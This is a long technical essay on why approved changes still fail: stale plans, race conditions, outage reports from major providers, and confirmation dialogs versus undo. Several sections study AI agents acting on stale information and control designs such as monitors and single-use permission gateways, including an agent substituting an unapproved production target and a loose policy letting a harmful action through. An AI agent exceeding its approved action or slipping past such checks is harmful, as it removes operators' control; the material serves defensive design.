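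Databases have no weight in this scheme, so a plan that deleted all of them would score zero and pass. The IAM condition doesn't seem to work either, because as printed it looks for resources of the exact type `aws_iam`, while the real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. A plan that gave a stranger administrator rights would therefore also pass. The tutorial simplifies on purpose, and its weights aren't suitable for copying. Still, the IAM mistake is easy to make, and the sample plans don't expose it because neither contains an IAM resource.

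A rule catches only what its author thought of, and only if the author wrote it correctly. CrowdStrike's automated validator, for instance, passed the faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. The database rule at the start of this section would miss changes to AWS's clustered databases, which have a different type, `aws_rds_cluster`.

In return, a rule checks the thousandth plan as thoroughly as the first. It also takes very little compute to run, so a team can check every plan for a mistake that happens once in five years. For each rule, the team should keep a sample plan that the gate must reject, and rerun these samples whenever someone edits the rules. A sample plan that created an IAM role would have exposed the tutorial's mistake.

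## Changes between approval and execution

A reviewer or policy gate evaluates a change against the system as it was when the tool made the preview. A longer time-of-check to time-of-use gap between approval and execution makes it more likely that the system has changed.

### The gap and its size

The problem comes from file-system security. Suppose a program with administrator rights saves a report for an ordinary user. It checks that the user may write to `/tmp/report`, then opens `/tmp/report` and writes. If the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file between those two steps, the program overwrites the passwords. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes such flaws as a change in the binding between a name and an object. Here, `/tmp/report` no longer refers to the file that was checked. The usual fix is to open the file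 once, then check it and write to it through the same file handle, so that later changes to the name have no effect.

People take much longer than programs, so waiting for their approval widens the gap. Suppose a plan depends on one fact that changes once a week on average, at random moments. A week has 168 hours, so the chance of at least one change during a 24-hour wait is

1 − e^(−24/168) ≈ 13%

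With ten such facts that change independently, the exponent is ten times as large:

| Time from preview to apply | One fact | Ten facts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 5 minutes | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Real changes are less regular. If one weekly release changes all ten facts together, the 24-hour figure falls back to 13%. During an outage, when several engineers are making repairs by hand, a fact may change several times an hour.

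The formula also doesn't apply to attackers, because they choose when to act. In *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat* (2006), Wei and Pu wrote that people had known about the file-system attacks for 30 years but considered them low risk because the attacker needed lucky timing. They showed that multiprocessor computers make the timing much less uncertain.

### Five repairs and what they miss

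Take the Lambda function with 128 MB of memory again. At noon, Terraform saves a plan to raise it to 256 MB, and the team approves. The team applies the plan at two o'clock. In the meantime, a colleague may have changed another resource through Terraform, an engineer may have raised the memory to 512 MB in the AWS console, or someone may have swapped the plan file for a different one. The common repairs respond differently:

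| Repair | Colleague's Terraform change | Console change | Swapped plan file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform's version check | Stops | Passes | Passes if the new file is also current |
| Lock on Terraform's records | Makes the colleague wait | Passes | Passes |
| Expiry after one hour | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Planning again and comparing | Stops if the plan differs | Stops | Stops |
| Hash of the approved plan | Passes | Passes | Stops |

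Terraform gives each snapshot of its state a *serial*, which rises with every new snapshot, and a *lineage*, an identifier shared by the whole series. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error*, the user apparentlymart explained that a saved plan file includes both values, and that Terraform treats the plan as stale and won't apply it unless both match those of the latest snapshot.

The check therefore compares Terraform's own records with each other. Terraform refreshes them before planning, so a console change made after that alters neither the serial nor the lineage, and the check should pass. Terraform would then halve the function's memory, although the approver had agreed to double it. A drift-aware change set reads the live function when CloudFormation creates the change set, so it could presumably miss a later repair too.

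The check can also reject a plan over an unrelated change, because one serial covers every resource in the state. If colleagues apply an average of three changes a day to the same state at random times, a plan that waits 24 hours has only an e^(−3), or about 5%, chance of still being current. The error doesn't show what changed. A reply in the forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests extracting the old snapshot from the plan file and comparing it with the current one by hand.

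A serial doesn't uniquely identify a snapshot, since two people who start from number 7 can each produce a number 8. HashiCorp's hosted service also compares a fingerprint of the contents. According to HashiCorp's *Error uploading state*, the service refuses a state with the same serial as an existing one but different contents.

The general method is *optimistic concurrency control*. Nobody reserves anything, but every change includes the version it is based on, and the system accepts the change only if that version is still current. In SQL, it can look like this:

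```
UPDATE functions SET memory = 256, version = 8
WHERE name = 'reports' AND version = 7;
```

If someone has changed the row since version 7, the command updates zero rows, and the program has to read the new values and start again. The database tests the version and changes the row in one step, so the row cannot change in between. Kubernetes offers the same protection when a request includes the version number of the object it is based on. The protection covers only the object that has the version number. If the approver agreed because another table showed few active customers, that table can change without affecting the row's version number.

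A lock reserves something for one user until they release it. HashiCorp's hosted Terraform handles one run at a time for each state, so a run waiting for approval holds up the runs behind it. If approval takes a day, a colleague with an urgent repair may well make the change in the AWS console, where the lock has no effect.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility where AI agents help operate instruments. One tool sends commands through a single-slot queue, so the queue rejects a command to move a motor during a scan. But it can't detect an operator moving the motor by hand, or a second program contacting the motor directly. The paper recommends placing the lock at the closest point to the instrument that all users share.

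A lock should also expire if its holder crashes. But the holder may only be slow, and may keep working after its lock has expired and someone else has taken it. Engineers handle this with *fencing*, in which each new holder gets a higher number and the target rejects any request whose number is lower than the highest it has received.

A time limit on an approval blocks every late apply, even if nothing has changed. It doesn't protect against changes made before it expires, such as a console change ten minutes after approval. A very short limit forces people to approve the same plan repeatedly, which can make them as inattentive as false alarms do.

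Terraform can compute a new plan just before the apply step, and a program can compare it with the approved one. Terraform reads the live function again, so the new plan shows 512 changing to 256 where the approved plan showed 128 changing to 256. The program has to compare the old values as well as the targets and totals, because both plans end at 256 and both summaries read "1 to change". Unknown values also look the same in both plans, whatever they turn out to be. If the team then applies the new plan, the remaining gap is the few minutes since Terraform computed it.

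A hash of an approved plan, like the one that identifies a Git commit, exposes any later edit to the plan. It doesn't show whether the plan is out of date, because an old plan still has the same contents. The hash must also cover everything that determines the action's effect. If someone approves the command `sh cleanup.sh` and the tool hashes only that text, the script can change before it runs without changing the hash.

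### Approved code and a moving main version

A code approval can go stale when the author adds commits to the branch or colleagues change the main version. By default, GitHub keeps an approval when new commits arrive after the review. The author, or anyone else with access to the branch, could then merge lines that no reviewer has read.

Teams can turn on a setting that dismisses approvals when someone adds commits. This ties each approval to the version the reviewer saw, but it requires more reviews, since correcting a typo cancels an approval just as adding a function does. GitHub can show a reviewer only the changes since their last review, so they can approve again quickly and still see everything new.

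Dismissal doesn't help when the main version changes. In the earlier example of the renamed function `send`, the branch hasn't changed, so the approval stands even though the merged program fails. A team can require each branch to include the latest main version before it merges, but then every merge makes all the other branches out of date. With 20 changes waiting and tests that take 30 minutes, testing and merging them one at a time takes 10 hours.

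A *merge queue* shortens this. Approved changes line up, and the code host tests several combinations at once:

1. It tests the main version with change A.
2. It tests the main version with A and B.
3. It tests the main version with A, B and C.

If all three pass, the last combination, which the tests have already covered, becomes the main version. If A fails, the host removes it and tests B and C again without it. The new call to `send` would fail at this stage instead of in the running program. The queue works best when failures are rare. If ten changes are waiting and each has a 95% chance of passing, the chance that all pass is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so some of the work starts again about 40% of the time.

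The queue can't catch a clash between changes if no test covers it. Suppose one change gives students a 60% discount, another gives new customers 50%, and the program adds discounts together. Each reviewer approved a reasonable offer, but nobody reviewed the combination, which gives a new customer who is a student 110% off.

### An old plan at AWS

In October 2025, an old DNS plan at AWS overwrote a newer one, even though the software had checked the old plan's age. DNS translates names into the IP addresses of servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes how the overwrite cut off DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use.

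One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the servers behind each DynamoDB address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to apply the plans. Before starting, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the addresses one by one. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor 1 checks plan 100, finds that it is the newest, and starts. Unusual delays force it to retry several addresses.
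2. The Planner writes many more plans, up to 130.
3. Enactor 2 applies plan 130 to every address and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. Enactor 1 reaches the main DynamoDB address for the region and replaces plan 130 with plan 100.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old, and the address loses all its servers.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and it collapsed under the backlog when it tried to catch up. Launches of new servers didn't fully recover until 1:50 pm.

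Each address update was a transaction, so no address ever had half of one plan and half of another. But the age check wasn't part of the transaction. If every update had carried the condition "only if the current plan is older than the new one", Enactor 1's write would have failed in step 4. The clean-up had a similar flaw, because it treated age as proof that a plan was no longer in use. A hash check would not have caught the problem, because nobody had altered plan 100.

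AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

### Agents that act on old information

An AI agent often reads something in one step and acts on it in the next, after the language model has taken time to decide. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a test called TOCTOU-Bench to study this. They took 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls, and judged that in 56 of them a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier call read it.

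They tried three repairs with the model GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage such sequences cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **A monitor** that watches for risky pairs of tool calls found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- **Fusing** two risky calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks, because the model no longer had to think in between.

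With all three together, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to about five of the 66 tasks. This improvement is small, and the starting point is unclear. Plans for 55 of the tasks (83%) were vulnerable, so the 12% must measure something different. The benchmark also counts opportunities for a harmful change, not actual harm. If a fact changes at random once a week, the chance that it changes during a gap of 1.77 seconds, the average in the combined test, is about 1 in 340,000.

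Fusing looks like the most useful of the three, but it removes the pause for a person to review what the agent found. The approver would have to approve a condition beforehand, such as "pay the invoice if it is still under $500", rather than a specific payment.

Web pages can change while an agent is deciding what to do. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. An advert might load late and move a button, a price might rise from $500 to $700 when the user's limit was $600, or a login code might expire before the agent acted.

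All ten agents failed every test with changing prices, changing stock or an expiring code. Three handled the layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code. The other seven click at a position on the screen, so they hit whatever is there by the time they click. One of the seven reads the page's code but still clicks by position, so reading it accurately didn't help.

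Jiang and colleagues propose recording every relevant change to the page while the model is deciding, and checking that record immediately before acting. If the page has changed, the agent stops and tells the user. They added this check to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and in none with it. Putting a written warning in its instructions instead made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly 10 seconds of deciding.

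The test counts stopping as a success, so the result doesn't mean that the agent finished the tasks. The agent would also stop for harmless changes, such as the constant refreshing of adverts on many pages. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action with a condition, such as a fingerprint of the button, and refuse the action if the condition no longer holds, as in optimistic concurrency control.

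### Approvals that work once

An approval can also remain valid after it is no longer needed. An agent that keeps its permission to restart a server could use it again next month, when the server is doing something else. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which each permission covers one exact action and works once.

The agent proposes an action, such as draining a machine (taking it out of service). A separate controller checks the proposal and signs a permission that includes the target, the parameters, an expiry time and the expected version of the target. The agent has no passwords for the target, so it sends its request and the permission to a gateway. The gateway checks that the two match, marks the permission as used, and only then contacts the target. If the agent has permission to drain a test machine and substitutes the production database, the gateway refuses.

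He and Yu tested whether several requests could use the same permission at once. They made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 permissions, and each permission went to exactly one attempt. In another test, 32 simultaneous calls produced a single change. These tests ran on one computer with a simulated target, so they are better evidence for the logic of the design than for how it would behave in a real company. In a further test, the gateway carried out a harmful action that a deliberately loose policy had approved.

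If the target's reply is lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and doesn't restore the used permission, so retrying the action requires a new one. This is clearly right for a refund, since a blind retry might pay the customer twice. For an idempotent change, such as setting the memory to 256 MB, the extra approval mostly adds delay.

He and Yu grade the last check before a change by where it happens. At level A, the target tests the condition and makes the change in one step, as in the SQL update. At level B, the gateway tests the condition and then sends the request, which leaves a short gap, such as the browser agent's 0.13 seconds. At level C, nobody tests the condition beforehand, and the gateway only observes the result. Cancelling a permission doesn't recall a request that the target has already accepted.

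Even level A doesn't prevent two reasonable approvals from causing harm together. In an example from He and Yu, a service runs on three machines and needs two of them. Two agents each get permission to drain a different machine, and each approval is reasonable while all three are running. Both permissions match their exact targets and versions, so both drains succeed and leave the service with one machine. Preventing this requires a shared record of how many machines can be out of service, which the target checks in the same step as each drain, but KedgeFlow doesn't have such a record yet.

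## Outages caused by changes that had passed review or validation

A harmful change can get through even when its approval is up to date. Between 2021 and 2026, Facebook, CrowdStrike, Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft each caused a worldwide outage with a change that had got past some safeguard. The companies' reports make it possible to compare what each safeguard checked, why the change passed, which effect the check didn't cover, and what made the damage larger or smaller.

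### A command that disconnected Facebook

Facebook links its data centers through a private backbone network. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone ran a command to check how much backbone capacity was available. According to Facebook (2021), the command disconnected the whole backbone. The company's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped it, but the tool had a bug.

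A safety rule in Facebook's DNS servers then made things worse. These servers stop announcing their addresses to the internet when they can't reach the data centers, because that usually means their own connection is faulty. The rule makes sense when one site fails, but this time every site lost contact at once, so all the DNS servers stopped announcing their addresses and nobody could find Facebook's servers.

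The engineers had lost remote access and many of their repair tools along with the network, so they had to travel to the data centers. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022) in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of 3.5 billion affected users across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

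Facebook hasn't published the command or the bug, and it told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add to its blog post. So it is unclear whether the audit tool checked the text of the command or predicted its result. A tool that predicted the result could have applied a simple rule, such as refusing any command that would leave no working connections.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

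CrowdStrike's Falcon program protects computers against attacks. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends the program small files of rules for spotting new kinds of attack, so it doesn't have to release a new version each time.

On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included computers at hospitals and airlines. Many of the 8.5 million crashed again each time they restarted.

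CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis — Channel File 291* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that could test 21 values when the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. At first this caused no trouble, because every rule had a wildcard in the last position. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never looked up the missing value. One of the new rules on 19 July had a specific pattern there, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

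CrowdStrike's Content Validator passed the file because it checked it against a written definition of the rule type, which listed 21 values. Nobody ran the new file before release in the program that would read it. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule type earlier, but with a test rule that matched any value. At the time, it also didn't release these files in stages. By 29 July, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

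### New code that nothing had used

Service Control checks requests to Google's cloud services against each customer's quotas. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to it and installed the new version region by region. The new code ran only if a quota policy called for it, and none did yet, so the rollout did not test it.

At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with accidentally blank fields entered the databases that Service Control reads. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the change to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

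Google reported that the new code couldn't handle errors and had no *feature flag*, a switch that turns a feature on for a few projects or regions at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google believes that a flag would have exposed the problem before it reached customers, according to the copy of the report published by Ventrata (2025).

Google had a "red button" for turning off the new check, and engineers had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) finds it odd that the button existed without a feature flag, because in its author's experience such buttons are built on top of feature flags. The restarting programs then overloaded the databases they depended on. According to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), the outage lasted three hours in total, and all regions but one recovered after two.

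### A permission that lengthened a file

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and scores visitors by how likely they are to be bots. The scoring model reads a file of *features*, the traits it uses to tell bots from people. On 18 November 2025, as Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day, a change to database permissions made that file too long:

1. Engineers gave database users explicit access to a second set of tables, which they could already use indirectly.
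2. A query that lists the features didn't specify which set to search, so it now found the same columns in both.
3. A program wrote the longer list into the feature file, and Cloudflare copied the file to every machine in its network.
4. The software that handles web traffic had room for 200 features. It received more and stopped with an error.

Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the model normally uses about 60 features, and doubling that gives about 120, well under 200. The list must have more than tripled, and Cloudflare's report doesn't explain the rest of the increase.

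Visitors to many sites saw error pages from 11:20 UTC. Traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but all their visitors got a bot score of zero, so sites that block bots would have turned real people away.

Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Cloudflare generated a new feature file every five minutes, and the file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster answered the query. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. Its status page also went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected an attack.

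### A fix that worked for three months

Over several weeks beginning in July 2026, Microsoft installed a fix on the gateway servers that receive connections to Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports that the fix then ran for more than three months without noticeable problems. But it contained a fault that made servers, especially newer ones with many processor cores, stop responding under certain loads. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used older machines and a different pattern of traffic.

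On 12 November, Microsoft's systems moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also handled email. About 14% of that gateway's servers were already out of use because of an unrelated problem. When North American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to fail, and Microsoft's systems sent their users to the remaining ones. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and the total load stays the same, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its normal load:

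| Servers missing | Load on each remaining server |
|---|---|
| 14% | 1.16 times normal |
| 50% | 2 times normal |
| 80% | 5 times normal |

At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. NDTV Profit's *A Hidden Software Bug From July* reports that Microsoft had divided the gateway into regional units to contain failures, but a separate fault disabled the barriers. Within about an hour, people in 74 countries and territories were reporting problems, according to figures from the tracking site Downdetector cited in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026).

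Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) estimates that millions of users lost email. Its traffic data show a return to normal almost 18 hours after the incident began. Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 14 November and found no permanently lost business messages, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

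### What the checks covered

| Outage | What the safeguard covered | Why the change passed | Effect it didn't cover | What widened or limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Maintenance commands | The audit tool had a bug | DNS servers withdrew from the internet | Engineers lost their tools, but past drills helped the restart |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The file, against a written definition | The definition listed 21 values | The program supplied only 20 | No stages, and computers crashed again on restart |
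| Google, 2025 | New code, region by region | No policy used the code yet | Blank fields crashed it | The policy spread in seconds, but an off switch existed |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Permissions, one part of the database at a time | The new access worked as intended | The feature file grew past a limit | The file went everywhere, and so did its replacement |
| Microsoft, 2026 | New code, by load tests and stages | The tests used older machines | Servers froze under heavy load | Rerouting spread the failure, and the regional barriers failed |

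For CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare, a diff of the edited object could have been perfectly accurate and still have given no warning. In simplified form, with an invented user name, Cloudflare's change might have looked like this:

```
+GRANT SELECT ON r0.* TO feature_reader;
```

The line is correct and the change improves security. The diff can't show the longer file or the limit of 200 features, because the query that depends on the permission isn't part of the change. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to find every query that reads the list of tables, then follow each result to the programs that use it. The shortened waiting time in the code-review example also affected code outside the diff, but that code was at least in the same repository.

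The other two outages fit this pattern less well. Facebook's command did far more to the backbone itself than its user intended, so an accurate preview of the network would have exposed the mistake. Only the withdrawal of the DNS servers was an effect on a dependent system. Microsoft's fault was in the changed code, where a reviewer could in principle have found it, but faults that appear only when many tasks compete for the same resource are very hard to see in a diff.

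Because reviewers can't follow every dependency, the program that reads the data should also check it. Cloudflare has since changed its software to keep the last working configuration if it can't read a new one, an approach it calls "fail stale". If that rule had been in place in November 2025, its machines would have ignored the long file and scored visitors with a slightly older one. This seems to me the most valuable of the repairs because it doesn't require anyone to predict that a permission could affect bot scores. It wouldn't help with a file that is readable but wrong, such as a list missing half of the features.

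### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged rollout, a company checks the error rates on the first machines it updates before updating the rest. The company doesn't have to predict which program will fail, because the actual programs run with the change. After the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike adopted this method for its rule files and gave customers some control over when they receive them.

The method works best for faults that appear quickly and often. Suppose a company has a million computers and updates 1,000 of them first. If the update crashes every machine, as CrowdStrike's file nearly did, the company loses 1,000 machines instead of a million. Now suppose the fault crashes one machine in 10,000 each hour:

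| Share updated | Computers | Expected crashes in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

If the company waits an hour at each stage, there is a 90% chance of no crashes in the first group. One crash in the second group would probably be mistaken for an ordinary fault, so the update would reach 100,000 machines before anyone had a clear reason to stop. Waiting a day at the first stage would help a little, by raising the expected number of crashes there to 2.4.

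Waiting between rollout stages doesn't expose a fault unless the conditions that trigger it occur. Microsoft spread its rollout over weeks, but the fault occurred only with heavier traffic and fewer servers than the gateway had at the time. Google's stages failed because it released the new code region by region, while the policy that would trigger the fault reached every region at once. A test policy with some fields left blank might have exposed the fault in the first region.

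Cloudflare rolled out its database change in stages, but not the feature file used for bot detection. Companies often have good reasons to send this kind of data everywhere within seconds. Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes because attackers change their methods, and a CrowdStrike customer who waits a day for new rules could be exposed to a new attack in the meantime. But a stage can be short. Cloudflare's software failed as soon as it loaded the file, so even a one-minute trial on 1% of machines would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

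Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and automatically reverses them if the error rate rises. It claims the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the problem.

A person or program also has to act on the warning. DENIC runs the registry for .de internet addresses. According to its *Final Report* (2026), an error in its software made about two-thirds of its new digital signatures invalid on 5 May 2026, and many .de sites were hard to reach for about three hours. The fault appeared only when several of the devices that hold the signing keys were in use, and the test system had only one. DENIC's monitoring tools detected the invalid signatures in live use, but the alerts "were not processed correctly", so nobody stepped in promptly.

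### Undoing the change

A fast rollback limits the damage from whatever the stages miss. Cloudflare's needed only six minutes to spread a good feature file, because it could use the same route as the bad one. Finding the cause and preparing the old file took much longer:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:20 | Errors begin | |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the cause | 2 hours 17 minutes |
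| 14:24 | They finish testing an older file | 47 minutes |
| 14:30 | The older file is in place worldwide | 6 minutes |

A staged rollout makes the cause of an outage quicker to find, because errors that start in the group that just received a change point to that change. Microsoft's engineers had no such clue in November, four months after the fix. Once they found the cause, their usual rollback tools couldn't quickly remove code that old, according to Head Topics' *Microsoft November 12 Outage Caused by July Code Change and Failover Cascade*. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the repair, restart it again and return it to service.

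Reversing a change doesn't always restore what it removed. In February 2026, a faulty change at Cloudflare withdrew some customers' blocks of internet addresses. Cloudflare (2026) reports that the change didn't reach every customer, because the company applied it step by step. Engineers restored about 800 blocks by reversing the change. A bug had deleted the settings for roughly 300 others, and engineers spent almost three more hours rebuilding those settings by hand.

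A fix can also depend on the system that failed. Facebook's engineers couldn't send a correction over a network that was down. Cloudflare has since set up backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 of its staff practised using it in April 2026.

Restarting can then overload systems, as it did at Google and Microsoft. At AWS in October 2025, the backlog overloaded systems. Facebook had practised for this by deliberately taking whole data centers offline, and it brought its services back gradually without another large failure.

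### Outages without a denominator

The five outages might suggest that review does little good, since every change got past some safeguard. But a change that review stops doesn't cause an outage, so no company publishes a report about it. Suppose two companies each make 10,000 changes a year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that would cause an outage | 100 | 5 |
| Stopped by review | 95 | 0 |
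| Outages | 5 | 5 |

In a hypothetical example, review stops 95% of dangerous changes at company A and none at company B. Each company publishes five outage reports, and all ten describe a change that passed review.

Lists of the worst outages also leave out the changes that went well. Dubie summarizes a review of 2025 by the monitoring company Cisco ThousandEyes, which found that configuration changes often caused major disruptions. That doesn't show that they are riskier than other changes, because companies may make many more of them. If configuration changes made up 90% of all changes and caused 70% of the outages, they would be safer than average. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes that year's incidents mostly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems.

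In one week in spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of the system that runs customers' programs, or about 2,600 a year at that rate. If one deployment a year caused a major outage, the failure rate would be about 0.04%. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the 50 it stopped or reversed, so the count doesn't measure how well its checks work.

A company could measure its checks directly by recording every change they block and later judging which would have caused harm. It could also plant faulty changes in a test system to measure the checks' recall, but the result would hold only for the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases for the new type of rule used a wildcard in the 21st field.

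## Confirmation dialogs compared with undo

Rolling back a release is a large-scale form of undo. Interface designers have long argued that undo protects people better than asking for confirmation first, and their argument applies to any preview that ends in a yes/no prompt.

### Why a routine question gets a routine yes

Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, based the argument on habit. In an email, Raskin (2002) defined a *gesture* as an action that a person finishes without conscious thought once they start it. Typing the letter "t" is a gesture for a beginner, while an experienced typist types "the" as one gesture.

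His son Aza Raskin applied the idea to warnings in a 2007 List Apart article, *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, which describes how closing a window and clicking "OK" become a single movement. InformIT's *Bad UI of the Week* gives the example of Safari, which asks for confirmation before closing a tab with a half-filled form. Users soon learn to press Command-W and then Enter, so the dialog adds a keystroke to each mistake without preventing it.

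Aza Raskin expected a louder warning to work no better, because people would only hurry to dismiss it. He also rejected the approach of the game Guild Wars, which makes players type a character's name before deleting it, because he thought players then concentrate on the typing instead of on whether they want to lose the character. He preferred Gmail's approach, which deletes a message at once, shows an undo link, and keeps the message in the trash for a while.

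These articles rely on experience more than measurement. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, Platt reports that he has never seen anyone read a confirmation dialog and gratefully click "No". UXmatters' *Are You Sure versus Undo* (2020) describes a more careful design that put the question inside the list row and ignored a second tap for a tenth of a second. People said they liked it, but some still deleted items by accident. Neither author counts the mistakes that a dialog prevented.

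### What the measurements show

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used reports from Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million security warnings shown to ordinary users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's encryption and 70.2% of Chrome's. People do heed some warnings, but the rate depends heavily on the browser and the kind of warning. Continuing isn't always a mistake, since many encryption warnings come from harmless faults in a site's setup.

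*Harder to Ignore?* (2014), a laboratory study by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, tested the effect of habit by having participants answer the same dialog repeatedly and then changing some of its text. With an ordinary dialog, the share of participants who responded to the change fell to about a third when there was more repetition. The extra repetition made no difference with two designs that forced participants to interact with the changed text.

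That result weakens Aza Raskin's case against typing a name. Typing may well distract people from asking whether they should delete anything at all, but it can stop them from deleting the wrong thing. Someone who means to delete `orders_test` and has to type `orders` has a chance to notice the mismatch. The dialog works better if it doesn't print the name, because people can copy a printed name without reading it.

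Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission prompts. This is consistent with the argument that people approve prompts out of habit, but doesn't prove it. If 7% of the agent's proposals were harmful, a careful user who rejected exactly those would approve 93%. A user who rejected 7% at random would have the same approval rate, but would approve about 93% of the harmful proposals. To tell these users apart, someone would have to record which proposals were harmful.

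A dialog that prevents few mistakes can still be worthwhile if the loss is large enough. Suppose a person deletes one file in 500 by mistake, and a two-second dialog prevents one in five of those mistakes. It then saves one file for every 2,500 deletions and takes up 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. That is far too long for a file that an undo button could restore in a moment. The same 83 minutes would be well spent to save a production database with no undo, and people are also less likely to confirm out of habit when they see a dialog once a year.

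### How undo is built

The simplest method is *soft deletion*, which marks data as deleted and removes it later. In PostgreSQL, it might look like this:

```
-- delete
UPDATE bookings SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 42;

-- undo
UPDATE bookings SET deleted_at = NULL WHERE id = 42;

-- clean up
DELETE FROM bookings WHERE deleted_at < now() - interval '48 hours';
```

Every other query now has to skip the marked rows, and any query that doesn't will show deleted bookings as current. The clean-up is still irreversible, so undo only delays permanent deletion by 48 hours.

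Delayed sending is a form of undo for messages. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. A longer delay would let senders cancel more emails they regret, but a commenter on Aza Raskin's article points out that it would annoy anyone who sends urgent mail.

*Versioned storage* keeps old copies of data when a program overwrites it. Restoring an old copy removes the mistake, but it also removes everything that people did afterwards. Brown and Patterson (2003) tackled this problem in *Undo for Operators*, which describes an email server with an undo function for its administrators. A program in front of the server records each request, such as delivering a message or moving it to a folder. If an administrator installs a faulty filter that deletes mail, recovery has three stages:

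1. **Rewind.** The system returns the stored data to its state before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The administrator fixes the filter.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats the users' recorded requests on the repaired server.

Mail that arrived after the mistake therefore survives. The replay can contradict what users have already seen, for example when the repaired filter removes a message someone has read. The system tracks these contradictions and compensates for them, for instance by leaving the user an explanation.

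If the effects lie in other companies' systems, there is no common storage to rewind. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) had described a method for long-running work in *Sagas*. They split the work into short transactions *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₙ and give each one except the last a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If the work stops after step *j*, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, so one of two sequences takes place:

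*T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₙ  or  *T*₁, … *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, … *C*₁

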